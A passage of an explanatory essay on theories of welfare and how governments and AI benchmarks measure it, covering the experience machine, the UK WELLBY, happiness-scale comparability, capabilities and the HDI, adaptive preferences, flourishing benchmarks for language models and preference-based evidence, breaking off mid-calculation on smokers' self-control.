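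Experiments that reverse the starting point test this last explanation. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people whether they would leave if they learned that they were already in a machine. Those told nothing about their real lives split roughly evenly, but a large majority of those told that they were really in prison chose to stay. If people refused Nozick's offer only because they care about reality, most should have wanted to leave. So attachment to the familiar probably explains part of the original response. It can't easily explain all of it, because about half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to leave the life they knew, with no promise that the real one would feel better.

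Another version of the case compares two lives instead of asking what anyone would choose. One woman lives a happy and accomplished life. A machine records her experiences and plays them to a second woman, who has been attached to it since birth, with a little extra pleasure at the end. Hedonism implies that the second woman has the better life. Many people find that hard to believe, and neither fear that the machine will break down nor attachment to the familiar seems to explain why. A hedonist can answer that we enjoy friendship and achievement most when we value them for their own sake, so it is useful for us to believe that they matter apart from how they feel. That would explain why we believe it even if it is false. But this answer would persuade only someone who already had strong reasons to be a hedonist.

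Suppose a council discovers that the tap water was slightly contaminated for a year. It has fixed the fault, nobody will fall ill, and residents will never find out unless the council tells them. They will feel better if it says nothing, so if welfare depends only on how people feel, silence is better for them. A hedonist can still say that the council has no right to hide the information, but can't say that residents are worse off for not having it.

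Hedonists also have to say whether cruel pleasures benefit people. Suppose a driver enjoys watching his neighbour pay a fine. The simplest answer is that the pleasure is good for him but the council should ignore it. This answer keeps hedonism as a theory of welfare but denies that everyone's welfare always deserves weight in a decision.

### Should economists have switched to happiness?

By the 2000s several prominent economists wanted their field to aim at making people happy rather than at satisfying their preferences. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), Daniel Hausman criticised them, arguing that "happiness" is too ambiguous to be the goal and that there are serious objections to identifying welfare with happiness. He made the same case against Kahneman's proposal to add up momentary pleasures. He concluded that information about happiness is sometimes useful, but that economists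 do better to keep preferences as their measure. Hausman also rejects the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, so he claims only that preferences are the more useful indicator of it.

Researchers who study wellbeing can reply that they don't need hedonism. Kahneman and colleagues had already said that they weren't endorsing Bentham's view and that their theory applies where a separate value judgement makes experience relevant. A council can count the discomfort of Ana's walk as bad for her without believing that nothing else is. This reply answers the philosophical objection but narrows the claim, because someone now has to decide when experience is the right thing to measure and how much weight to give it relative to everything else.

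They can also point out that errors in memory distort preferences. Anyone who measured welfare by choices would conclude that the longer cold-water trial was better for the people who chose to repeat it. Hausman's complaint about ambiguity is harder to answer when a government needs a single number for a calculation.

### The WELLBY

The UK government has partly made the switch that Hausman opposed. Its departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* when they weigh the costs and benefits of significant public spending. Officials start from market prices and turn to other methods where prices are missing or misleading. One of these is wellbeing valuation, in which analysts look for statistical relationships between life satisfaction and things such as parks or jobs, rather than asking people how much these have changed their lives. The evidence therefore comes from what people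 have lived through, not from their predictions.

The unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Suppose the road charge raised life satisfaction by 0.3 points, on average, for 10,000 residents over two years:

$$0.3 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 = 6{,}000 \text{ WELLBYs}$$

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. At those values, the charge would be worth £78 million, with a range of £60 million to £96 million, before discounting the second year.

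But an effect of 0.3 points would be remarkable. HM Treasury's guidance describes a study for Anglian Water, which estimated that water bursting into people's homes lowered their life satisfaction by 0.273 points for three months. Few drivers or pedestrians would gain that much from a road charge. A more realistic effect might be 0.01 points, which a survey could easily miss or produce by chance. Yet across a million residents, 0.01 points each adds up to 10,000 WELLBYs a year, worth £130 million. HM Treasury has less confidence in estimates for such marginal changes in people's lives, and gives extra trips to the cinema as an example.

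The Anglian Water study also shows how much the choice of method can affect an estimate. Using the WELLBY, analysts put the cost of sewage flooding outside a home at £16,375 per property. The nearest comparable figure from surveys that asked customers what they would pay was £7,200. HM Treasury suggests the figures differ partly because the first method used real floods, while the second asked people about reducing a hypothetical risk.

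The guidance begins its definition with "Wellbeing is about how people feel", but the £13,000 is a price for a judgement about life as a whole. The Office for National Statistics also asks people how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and whether the things they do are worthwhile. *Quarterly personal well-being statistics, August 2026* still gives separate estimates for all four questions, but HM Treasury recommends no standard way to put a price on the other three. A policy that made people less anxious every day without changing their view of their lives would therefore produce no WELLBYs.

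The February 2026 edition of the Green Book keeps the WELLBY at the same price and refers officials to the separate wellbeing guidance for that figure. On 23 June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), she replied that it dated from 2021 and offered a meeting with a minister, but didn't promise a revision. In HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), published the same month, officials promise only to keep the wider collection of guidance under review.

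The WELLBY is attractive partly because it counts a point on its scale the same for rich and poor, which avoids Greaves and Lederman's objection to adding up gains in money. But it assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone.

### Is one person's 7 another person's 7?

Suppose Ana and Ben feel equally good about their lives, but Ana rates hers 6 out of 10 because she reserves 9 and 10 for almost impossibly good lives, while Ben rates his 8. If the only difference is that Ben's ratings are always two points higher, comparing their ratings would mislead us, but a one-point rise would still mean the same improvement for both. If Ana also fits the same range of feelings into fewer points on the scale, a one-point rise is a bigger improvement for her than for Ben.

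For pain, Kahneman and colleagues have some evidence that people share a scale. In 53 of the colonoscopies, an observer estimated the patient's discomfort every minute. The peak and end of these estimates predicted the patient's later rating, with a correlation of 0.71. Scales that run from unpleasant to pleasant also have a natural zero, since most of us can recognise a moment that is neither. Life satisfaction is harder to compare, because an observer can see a patient wince but can't see that Ben is fairly satisfied with his life, and the 0 to 10 question has no obvious neutral point.

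Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made the most damaging version of this criticism in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Survey answers put people in ordered categories, but the data don't show how far apart those categories are. Suppose everyone in the north of a city answers 6, while half the people in the south answer 4 and half answer 7. The north averages 6 and the south averages 5.5. But if the step from 6 to 7 is much larger than the others, the true values behind answers of 4, 6 and 7 might be 4, 5 and 8. The south would then have the higher average, at 6 compared with 5 for the north.

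Economists often try to get round this by assuming that happiness, beneath the categories, follows a normal distribution in each group. Bond and Lang show that the ranking of the averages is then secure only if both groups have exactly the same variance. Say that happiness has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the north, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the south. If we stretch the top of the scale by replacing each value $x$ with $e^x$, which keeps every person in the same order, the average becomes

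$$E[e^x] = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. That gives about 4.5 for the north and 6.9 for the south, so the ranking reverses. Where the happier group is the one with more spread, stretching the bottom of the scale can do the same. Bond and Lang applied this reasoning to nine well-known areas of happiness research, and in each they could reverse the standard results with transformations that they considered plausible.

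Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) that most reversals require people to use the scale in a strongly uneven way, and that the evidence suggests people treat the steps as roughly equal. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for nearly all the variables they examined.

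Bond and Lang are right that the answers alone can't establish a ranking, and Kaiser and Vendrik don't deny it. The dispute is about how odd a scale we should take seriously. An adviser would be sensible to work out how uneven the steps would have to be to change a conclusion, and to report that. A conclusion about unemployment may survive very uneven steps, while one about a small difference between two cities may not. The WELLBY requires more than a ranking, because saying that 6,000 WELLBYs are worth £78 million assumes that moving a desperate person from 2 to 3 is worth exactly as much as moving a contented one from 8 to 9.

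### Getting used to things

A change in life satisfaction may also fade. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Andrew Clark and colleagues followed people in Germany over many years. They found that satisfaction changed most around the time of a marriage, a divorce or the death of a spouse, and they couldn't rule out that people later returned fully to their earlier level. But men showed little sign of getting used to unemployment.

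Fading can greatly change the value of a policy. If a new park raises life satisfaction by 0.4 points for ten years, each resident gains 4 WELLBYs. If the effect halves every year, each gains slightly less than 0.8 over the same period. Researchers who stopped measuring after twelve months could not tell which case applied without assuming something about the other nine years.

Ana's score could return to its old level for two reasons. She may have stopped minding the walk, or she may mind it as much as ever but now judge her life against those of the other night cleaners, so that a 7 no longer means what it did when she worked days. Moment-to-moment ratings could help distinguish these explanations, because they don't require her to compare her life with anyone else's.

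If the ratings show that Ana really has stopped minding the walk home, an experiential account implies that it no longer makes her worse off, except through its effects on the rest of her day. That seems right for some losses, but it is harder to accept when someone has become content with very little. Ana still spends an hour of every night walking when she could be asleep or having breakfast with her daughter.

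## Are some things good for people whether or not they want them?

Ana may have stopped minding her walk home, but she still sleeps less every night because of it, and any dangerous stretch of road is as dangerous as it was when it frightened her. On an objective-list account, the lost sleep and the danger can make her worse off even if she feels nothing as she walks and wouldn't pay for a night bus.

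Most objective lists include happiness, so people who accept a list can agree with hedonists that misery is bad, but they think other things matter too. The woman who spends her whole life attached to the experience machine has plenty of pleasure but no friends or achievements, and the man who counts blades of grass has very little of what any list includes. Objective lists therefore fit many people's belief that neither life goes well.

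Critics complain that a list doesn't explain why some things are on it and others aren't. Its defenders can answer that hedonists have a list too, with one item, and find it just as hard to explain why pleasure is good. That seems fair, but a longer list is harder to use, because an adviser who cares about five goods has to know how much of one is worth giving up for another.

### What people are able to do and be

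The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which is closely related to the objective list. They distinguish functionings, the things a person does or is, from capabilities, her real opportunities to do or be those things. In Sen's example, one person is fasting for religious reasons and another is starving because he has no money. They may be equally hungry, but only the first has the capability to eat.

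If two residents stay at home every evening, one because he dislikes going out and the other because the buses near her stop at six, only the first has the freedom to go out. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum's view that people "may or may not exercise" such freedoms, because "the choice is theirs". A council that followed this approach would run an evening bus and let both residents decide whether to use it.

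Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her as allowing additions to the list but no removals, since losing any of the ten would violate human dignity. Her list is mainly about what societies owe people, which is a narrower question than how well a life goes. A government that secured all ten capabilities for someone would have largely met its obligations to her, but she might still have a poor life if she used none of them. Sen never endorsed a fixed list. He thought communities should choose through public discussion which capabilities matter, and that the right choice depends partly on what the list is for.

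### Turning a list into a number

The best-known measure based on these ideas is the Human Development Index (HDI), which Sen helped design and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out its three dimensions. The index measures a long and healthy life by life expectancy at birth, knowledge by expected and average years of schooling, and a decent standard of living by national income per person.

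UNDP converts each figure to a scale from 0 to 1, between a minimum and a maximum value. It takes the logarithm of income, which, as The English School's *New HDI 2010* explains, reflects the diminishing importance of extra money. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year counts for as much as going from $20,000 to $40,000. UNDP's *Technical notes* define the HDI as the geometric mean of the three results:

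$$\text{HDI} = (I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

Until 2010, UNDP used the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, and switching between them can reverse a ranking. Suppose one country scores 0.9 for health, 0.5 for education and 0.7 for income, while another scores 0.69 for all three. The first country has the higher ordinary average (0.70 versus 0.69) but the lower geometric mean (0.68 versus 0.69), because uneven scores lower the geometric mean. If health gets twice the weight of each of the other two, the first country's geometric mean rises to 0.73 and it leads again.

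A country's score also depends on the minimum and maximum values. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) fixed them in advance, at 25 and 85 years for life expectancy. In earlier editions, UNDP took them from the countries' own results, so a country's score could fall because another country had improved.

Any such formula also determines how much of one good makes up for a loss of another. Take a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 per person. With the minimum values that UNDP now uses, 20 years and $100, one more year of life expectancy raises the health score by a fortieth. About $59 more income per person would raise the country's HDI by the same amount. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000, the equivalent figure is about $5,460. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised this feature in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development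 Index* (2012), warning that even slight economic growth could raise a poor country's HDI while its life expectancy fell. UNDP presumably never meant to value life this way. But a city council that combined asthma rates, journey times and household budgets into one score would be setting similar trade-offs, and it would do better to work them out before using the score.

### Learning to live with less

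The main reason not to rely on asking people what they want, or how they feel, is that people who have had little for a long time may stop wanting more. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster compares them to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes the fox from someone who deliberately trains himself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, and it would probably change back if the grapes hung lower. Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice when those wants may result from having had no choice.

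Sen argued that contentment, like desire, adapts to circumstances. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey conducted in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought it much more likely that the widows had learned to expect little than that nearly all of them were well.

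Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet they showed no anger about it until a government programme taught them about their condition. Then they began to demand improvements. If officials had been tracking satisfaction, they might have concluded that the programme had made the women worse off.

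These cases show that people's reports can badly understate harm, but defenders of the other accounts can accept that. Once the women in Andhra Pradesh knew more, they wanted clean water, so the informed version of the preference-satisfaction account gives the right answer. A hedonist can say that dysentery is miserable even for people who consider it normal. To show that a list is needed, we would have to find someone who knows the facts, feels fine and still doesn't want the good she lacks. But in that case we also have the least reason to think the list is right and she is wrong.

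### Disability and the charge of adaptation

Many disabled people say that they are content with their lives and wouldn't want a cure. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016) against treating them like the Singur widows, as people who have made the best of a bad situation.

Almost everyone's preferences adapt to what is available. A man who grew up far from the sea may have no wish to sail, and nobody thinks this is a misfortune. So adaptation alone doesn't discredit a preference. To discount it, we also have to believe that the person's situation is bad for her. There is separate evidence of this for the women in Andhra Pradesh, since dirty water makes people ill whatever they think of it. But whether disability makes a life worse overall is the question in dispute, so anyone who dismisses disabled people's testimony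 as adaptive is assuming what they need to prove.

Barnes holds that being disabled in itself makes a person different, not worse off. Her argument about testimony doesn't establish that, and she accepts that a disability can involve real losses. A defender of Nussbaum's list could reply that blindness removes part of a central capability. But losing one good doesn't determine how well a whole life goes, especially when people may gain other goods through the same condition, and when some of the loss comes from stairs without ramps or employers who won't hire disabled people. Another test comes from Elster's fox. If a preference is sour grapes, it should change once the person can have what they had dismissed, yet some deaf people who could have a cochlear implant choose not to.

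The evidence on health supports taking the testimony seriously. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and more than half of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Because people may give interviewers cheerful answers, Jason Riis and colleagues prompted 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people to record their mood at random moments for a week, in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). The two groups' moods were much the same, although the healthy people had expected dialysis to make life far worse. One likely reason for their mistake is that people who imagine an illness think about the treatment and forget the ordinary parts of a patient's day, such as meals and time with family.

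Such errors affect which treatments governments fund. Health economists often ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a condition. Someone who answers "four" values the condition at 0.4, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. In *The Utility of Different Health States as Perceived by the General Public* (1978), David Sackett and George Torrance found that the public valued life on home dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. Keeping a dialysis patient alive for ten more years therefore produces the equivalent of 3.9 years of full health on the public's figure and 5.6 on the patients'. Restoring a dialysis patient to full health for ten years produces a gain of 6.1 years on the public's figure and 4.4 on the patients'.

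Using patients' valuations of life with a condition makes it more worthwhile to save the lives of people who have the condition, but less worthwhile to cure or prevent it. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, uses the public's valuations, partly because the public pays. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency has preferred the valuations of people who live with the condition. The public's valuations are hard to defend when they rest on mistaken beliefs about patients' lives, particularly if they count against keeping a disabled person alive.

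Patients' contentment is also an incomplete measure of their welfare. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that drains waste into a bag, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients were about as happy as the current ones, but they would give up more of their lives to avoid having a colostomy again. They may have misremembered what it was like, or they may care about things that don't affect their mood, such as being able to swim or travel without planning. A list of capabilities would include things like these.

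### Goods that leave people cold

Suppose the council sends a volunteer every week to befriend a retired man who likes being alone. Friendship is on the list, but if the visits do not appeal to him at all, it is hard to see what good they have done him. This is the thought behind Railton's claim that nothing is good for a person unless it connects with what he would find attractive.

Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that philosophers conflate several ideas on this question. One is that each person has authority over what is good for him. This simply denies the objective-list account, so it can't serve as an argument against it. Another is that nobody can be alienated from his own good, which Alwood thinks everyone has to reject. He imagines John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John gets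 something ordinary that he wanted and sincerely denies that it did him any good. If welfare consists in satisfied desires, John has benefited anyway, so people can be alienated from their own good on that theory too.

The remaining idea is that a good can't benefit someone whom it leaves emotionally cold. Alwood points out that a hedonist can accept this and still think pleasure is good for people whether or not they want it, because pleasure doesn't leave anyone cold. That reply doesn't work for knowledge or friendship, which can leave people cold. Someone who counts these as goods could instead adopt a mixed view, that they benefit only people who appreciate them. On this view, the retired man gains nothing from the visits. But if he came to enjoy the volunteer's company, he would gain more from it than from enjoying a crossword just as much.

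The mixed view is compatible with the argument from adaptive preferences, as long as what matters is how people respond to a good once they have it, and not whether they wanted it beforehand. Clean water could then count as good for the women in Andhra Pradesh, who had not been asking for it, if they valued it once they had it. An adviser who accepted this view could recommend a service that nobody had requested, but would need to check afterwards whether people valued it.

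### Who writes the list?

Nussbaum worked on her list in discussion with women in India, and she keeps its entries general so that each society can fill them in. She hopes that people of different religions could accept it as a basis for politics without agreeing on what life is for. Critics reply that an American philosopher still wrote it, and that some traditions rank political participation or individual choice well below family duty. The entries are opportunities, which reduces the problem because nobody has to vote or play. But money spent on one opportunity isn't available for another, and most states don't treat children's schooling as optional.

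Researchers who want AI systems to promote well-being now face the same difficulties. AI developers have mostly trained systems on people's preferences, a practice that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises for treating preferences as fundamental. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues propose that developers aim to promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Their team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They note that people may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to understanding.

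Laukkonen and colleagues add perfectionism to the usual three families of theory. It holds that a good life consists of developing virtues and human capacities. They decline to choose among the four because virtues help people reach their goals, and reaching goals brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but the choice matters most when the theories disagree, as they do about whether to tell residents that their water was briefly contaminated. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that when values fundamentally conflict, designing an AI system involves an "inescapable exercise in normative choice".

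They suggest basing systems on values that recur across many cultures, such as safety, relationships, agency and making sense of one's life. These are close to Nussbaum's list, and they admit that not everyone accepts even these values. To avoid imposing one ideal, they mainly rely on letting users and communities decide what a system should pursue, with many bodies overseeing it. They don't settle who has the right to define flourishing, or when a system may resist what a user asks for.

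### Scoring AI systems on human flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores language models on seven dimensions. Five of these (character, relationships, happiness, meaning and health) come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake. The sixth, financial stability, comes from a longer measure he also proposed, which includes it because it helps to sustain the others. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches and directed the research, added faith, drawing on studies by the Barna Group, which researches religion and culture. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing, not a component of it. Financial stability and faith therefore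 don't meet the tests he used to choose the first five.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions, and more than three-quarters have fixed answers, many from existing exams. Language models acting as experts grade the rest. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, and one of the judges was GPT-4o mini, also from OpenAI. The overall score is a geometric mean, as in the HDI, so o3's 43 for faith pulled it down. Without faith, o3 would have scored 78. The scores also don't measure anyone's flourishing. A model can raise its health score by answering anatomy questions correctly, even if nobody becomes healthier.

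Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, show how much scores under the seven headings depend on the grading standard. The team, also from Gloo, put a revised set of 807 questions to 20 models and graded the answers by both a general standard and a Christian one. The average score fell from 78 to 61 under the Christian standard, with a drop of 31 points for faith but only 5 for health. The ranking also changed, with Grok 4 tied for first under the general standard but tied for eighth under the Christian one, where Qwen3 235B led.

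In one example, a user is struggling to forgive a friend. An answer that recommended forgiveness for the user's own healing scored lower on the Christian version than one that recommended it because of God's grace. Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models have a secular worldview. That may be right, but the standard gives credit for citing Scripture and nobody had asked the models to cite it, so they were likely to score lower anyway. The comparison is better evidence that people can agree that "meaning" and "character" are goods while disagreeing about what either involves.

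Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, address the choice of list by inviting researchers, clinicians and others to submit criteria. They combine these with existing benchmarks, including Gloo's, for a total of 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks. A language model drafted each criterion for the team's experts to review, another model played teenage and adult users in six-turn conversations, and a third graded the transcripts. The ten models they tested showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%.

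The automated judge matched the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. However, 19 outside experts checked only 18 of the 809 criteria, and on the four that several people rated, pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. The ranking also depends on the weighting. GPT-5.6 Luna is second best at avoiding harmful behaviour when every conversation counts equally, but fourth when every benchmark does.

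Some of the criteria conflict with what users ask for. In one conversation, a simulated user is deciding whether to move for a better job, loses patience with balanced advice and demands a definite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra replies, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because the model made the user's decision for her. On a simple preference-satisfaction account, she got the help she wanted. Whether the blunt answer was bad for her depends partly on what happens after the conversation, which can't be observed for a simulated user. *Position* (2026) proposes following up with real users days or weeks later, using established well-being questionnaires and measures specific to the decision they made.

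## Are preferences good evidence of welfare?

A researcher who contacted the woman with the job offer a few weeks later would be using her current feelings to check her earlier request, and treating both as evidence of her welfare. Most of us also treat other people's wishes as evidence. If a friend asks for the window seat, we assume she will enjoy the flight more there, without first deciding whether welfare consists in getting what you want.

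Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend economists on similar grounds. They don't believe that welfare is preference satisfaction, but they argue that economists can measure benefits by what people would pay without having a theory of welfare. Economists need only assume that preferences reliably indicate what is good for people when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Philosophers call this the evidential account.

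Hausman later set out three conditions for treating a person's choices as evidence of her welfare:

1. She has true beliefs about which alternatives are open to her.
2. She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
3. She is choosing for her own benefit.

A resident who opposes the road charge because she thinks it is £15 a day, when it is £5, fails the first condition. One who knows the price but can't imagine getting used to the bus may fail the second. The pensioner who objects on behalf of night cleaners fails the third.

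The conditions also handle several cases that are problems for the preference-satisfaction account. The thirsty hiker at the polluted river doesn't meet the first condition, and few people would call Parfit's addict a competent judge when he wakes up wanting another dose. Your wish for the stranger on the train to recover doesn't meet the third, so it isn't evidence that his recovery benefits you.

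To apply the second condition, we need some idea of what is good for people, which seems to bring back the theory that Hausman hoped to avoid. He answers that platitudes are enough. Nearly everyone agrees that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, other things equal, whichever theory of welfare they hold. Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, points out that we don't need to study people's choices when a platitude already covers the case, but can't check the conditions without one. He suggests a charitable reading, on which we use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, then trust their choices in similar situations. Parents usually choose sensible shoes for their children, so we might trust them on whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, even though no platitude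 covers that question.

### Reliable compared with what?

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this defence is incomplete. Its supporters still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence we have. Suppose informed people thinking only of themselves pick the better of two flats 70% of the time. Their choices are evidence of what is good for them, but if an adviser could choose correctly 80% of the time by looking at how earlier tenants fared, those tenants' records would be better evidence.

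Hersch argues that the argument from platitudes supports other measures just as well as it supports preferences. Most of us would agree that people can usually judge how their own lives are going, so life-satisfaction surveys are often good evidence too. Surveys can mislead, as with Sen's contented beggar, or the people in an old experiment who reported more satisfaction with their whole lives after finding a dime on a photocopier, but choices can mislead as well. If conditions make only one measure good evidence, we should use that measure. If they make two measures good evidence and the two favour different policies, the evidential account gives us no way to choose between them.

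Hersch accepts that the measures mostly agree, but offers two cases where they don't. In the first, from colonoscopy research, patients preferred a longer procedure with more total pain as long as it ended gently. This example is weaker than it looks, because Hausman can reply that patients who misremember their pain aren't competent judges of it. The second case is harder for Hausman to answer. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that income and happiness are much more closely correlated within a country than between countries or over time. Other economists dispute this, but if he was right, a government that judged economic growth by what people can afford to buy would value it far more than one that judged it by life satisfaction, and we couldn't use platitudes about welfare to decide which government was mistaken.

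Choices may be easier to observe than other measures of welfare, and following them may show more respect for people's autonomy. Hersch points out that these practical advantages aren't reasons to think that choices measure welfare more accurately.

### Welfare as people themselves see it

Respect for autonomy can also be a reason to defer to people's own views of their welfare. Haybron and Tiberius (2015) argue in *Well-Being Policy* that a government that respects its citizens may not assume any theory of welfare when trying to improve their lives. It should promote what the people affected see as good for them, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. This view, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, is about policy, so someone could accept it and still believe that some citizens are wrong about what is good for them.

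Haybron and Tiberius want policy to follow "personal welfare values", meaning what a person regards as important to how her own life goes, rather than her mere preferences. A father may prefer driving to taking the train every morning but value being home before his children are asleep. A road charge that got him home earlier could serve his values while frustrating his preference. But in an earlier working paper, *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012), they conclude that no single method can establish what people value and that the answer will often be partly indeterminate. They also recommend that headline statistics include how people feel about their lives, because so many people care deeply about that.

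Hersch objects in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that this proposal helps least on controversial questions, where we most need it. The main theories of welfare agree with each other and with most citizens about health and freedom from suffering, so we could use any of them there. On more controversial questions, anyone applying the proposal has to separate people's values about their own welfare from their other values, and justify the claim that people's views about their welfare are rarely badly mistaken. Both tasks seem to require a theory of welfare, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

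This is a good objection to treating citizens' values as evidence of what is good for them. It doesn't defeat the argument from respect, which is about who is entitled to decide. A government could owe people deference about their own lives even where they are often wrong.

Hersch proposes a compromise between the three families of welfare theory. For policy purposes, something counts towards welfare only if a person experiences it, endorses it and isn't deceived about it. He compares this to three friends who settle on watching volleyball because one wants a sport with a ball, one wants no physical contact and one wants teams. A happy friendship passes all three tests, but a life in the experience machine fails the last one. The compromise should offend few people, but it undercounts welfare. A council that followed it would ignore any benefit that even one family of theory leaves out, such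 as knowledge that residents gain but take no pleasure in.

### What people would choose and what they think would make them happier

Experiments can partly answer Sarch's question about reliability. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues described pairs of options to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. One pair was a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Respondents said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier life.

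The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, though answers to a two-way question would match about half the time even if they were unrelated. Agreement varied from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on the scenario and the wording. It was lowest in scenarios that resembled what students considered important decisions in their lives, where an adviser would most like to rely on that agreement.

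Expected happiness predicted people's choices better than any other single factor, but people also gave weight to a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status. They were also more likely to choose the option with more money than to say it would make them happier. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this could make values calculated from well-being data systematically higher than those based on what people will pay. If money matters less to people's happiness than to their choices, it takes more money to make up for a given loss of happiness. This may partly explain why the WELLBY gave a higher cost for sewage flooding than Anglian Water's customer surveys did.

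Both answers were predictions about imaginary choices, so the 83% doesn't tell us how often people choose what will actually make them happier. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), by the same four economists, studied a real decision. It surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. Their rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between prestige and other features of a post than their expected happiness at each hospital did. Life satisfaction came closer to their choices than happiness did, as in the earlier study.

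A student who picks the prestigious hospital despite expecting to be less happy there may care about more than happiness. But the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have argued that people who are trying to choose sensibly put too much weight on things they can count, such as pay, and too little on how they will feel. On that view, the student is making a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues offer the first explanation as an alternative, but their data fit both explanations.

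Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021) tested whether people choose well by following them after a decision. People who couldn't make up their minds, for example about leaving a job or a partner, used a website's virtual coin toss to help them decide, more than 20,000 times. Those whose toss came up for an important change were more likely to make it, and six months later they reported being happier than those whose toss came up for staying put. If participants had weighed their options accurately, the two groups should have been about equally happy, so participants seem to have been too cautious. But the study covered only people who found the choice close enough to leave to a coin, and those pleased with the result may have been more likely to answer the follow-up survey.

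### Do cigarette taxes make smokers happier?

Smoking is a good test of the evidential account because economists have two theories of it that fit smokers' purchases equally well but have opposite implications for their welfare. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction, smokers weigh the pleasure against the later harm, including the harm of becoming more addicted, and decide that smoking is worth it. In Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi's rival theory, smokers want to smoke less in future but give in when the time comes.

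The theories differ in how people discount the future. A rational addict multiplies a benefit or harm that is $k$ periods away by $\delta^k$, where $\delta$ is a number slightly below 1. A smoker with poor self-control multiplies it by $\beta\delta^k$, where $\beta$ is also below 1, so everything in the future shrinks relative to the present. To keep the sums simple, let $\delta$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.5. Say that a cigarette gives 6 units of pleasure when smoked and does 10 units of harm much later. When the smoker thinks about next week's cigarette, he discounts both:

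$$0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 10 = -2$$

So he plans not to smoke it. When next week comes, the pleasure is immediate and only the harm is discounted:

$$6 - 0.5 \times 10 = 1$$

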